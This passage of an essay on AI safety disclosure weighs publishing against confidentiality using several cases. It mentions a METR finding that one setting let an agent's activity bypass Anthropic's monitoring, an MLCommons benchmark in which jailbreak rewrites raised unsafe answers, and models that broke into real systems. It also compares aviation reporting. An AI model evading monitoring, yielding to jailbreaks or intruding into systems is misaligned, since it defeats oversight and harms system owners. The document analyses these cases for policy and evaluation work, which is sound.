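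Temporary secrecy can be useful. During three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting could make an AI agent's activity bypass the company's monitoring. The evaluator also found a fault that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day. Publishing either weakness before it was fixed would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it. That risk justifies delaying publication of the technical details, but it does not justify withholding the finding after the repair.

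### Public totals and restricted details

MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, publishes overall results and shares sensitive details only with approved reviewers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. They used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and weapons of mass harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when they rewrote the requests using known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

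Readers can see each model's overall grade and how much its safety declined under attack, but they can see the failure rate in each category only for all eight models together. If that rate is 10%, a hospital choosing a model can't tell whether every model failed 10% of the time or one failed 80% of the time and the other seven never failed.

Maple and colleagues withhold those figures partly because they are not accurate enough. With 24 independent requests, the margin of error for a model that fails 20% of the time is about 16 percentage points either way. The benchmark used several attacks on each request, which narrows the margin, but less than new requests would. The AI system that judged the answers also made too many mistakes. MLCommons plans to publish each model's category results once it can give proper margins of error, except for weapons of mass harm, where it expects to keep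 publishing only pooled figures.

The exact prompts also stay private, because criminals could reuse them and developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts without making the models safer in general. Confidentiality protects the accuracy of the test, which is a better reason for it than protecting a company from embarrassment. Maple and colleagues also treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result, whereas MLCommons can release a withheld one later.

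Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the restricted material, which includes the prompts, the models' answers and the scoring records. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons carried out the attacks. That is a start, but a reviewer with no stake in the results would be more convincing, because MLCommons works closely with the AI industry and the paper's contributors include employees of Microsoft, Nvidia and Google DeepMind.

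The providers could do little to stop publication because all eight models were freely available. A provider could decline only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. However, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse the access that a deeper test would need.

### Confidential reports in aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and removes names and other identifying details from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA publishes many of the anonymised reports in a searchable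 database and warns the FAA and the industry about hazards.

In this system, unlike the EU's, the agency that collects the reports cannot punish anyone. It would be hard to copy for AI companies, because removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies could have trained the model. It might suit individual employees better, since an engineer could report that a team had skipped part of a weapons test without publicly accusing the company.

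### The case against confidentiality

The effectiveness of confidential reporting depends on the people who receive the reports. A regulator may rely on the industry for technical knowledge, and its staff may hope to work there later. Dranove and Jin cite an argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers with strong reasons to influence the system. These sellers can also try to influence a regulator that receives their reports confidentially, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they could not compare the regulator's decisions with the evidence.

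Independent evaluators face similar temptations if they want a company to invite them back. American law makes some bank examiners and auditors wait before joining a company they have examined, and nuclear inspectors rotate between plants. Charnock and colleagues consider similar rules for AI evaluators but warn that, because few people have the necessary skills, strict rules could leave too few evaluators to do the work. They put more weight on requiring evaluators to declare conflicts of interest.

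Confidentiality also reduces the number of people who can catch a mistake. If Google DeepMind's biology results had not been public, Reed and colleagues could not have shown that those results looked more alarming beside expert scores. A small government office receiving reports from every developer might not have made the comparison.

When a report stays confidential, other companies also lose a warning. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems. A regulator could have passed on the same warning without naming OpenAI, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but it would first have had to realise that other developers might have the same problem.

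Finally, a company under no public pressure can accept a private recommendation and do nothing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body. They also want evaluators to have whistleblower protection, which SB 53 already gives to some employees. Reporting to a government body is the hardest step to arrange while reviews are voluntary, because a company may refuse to admit evaluators who could report it.
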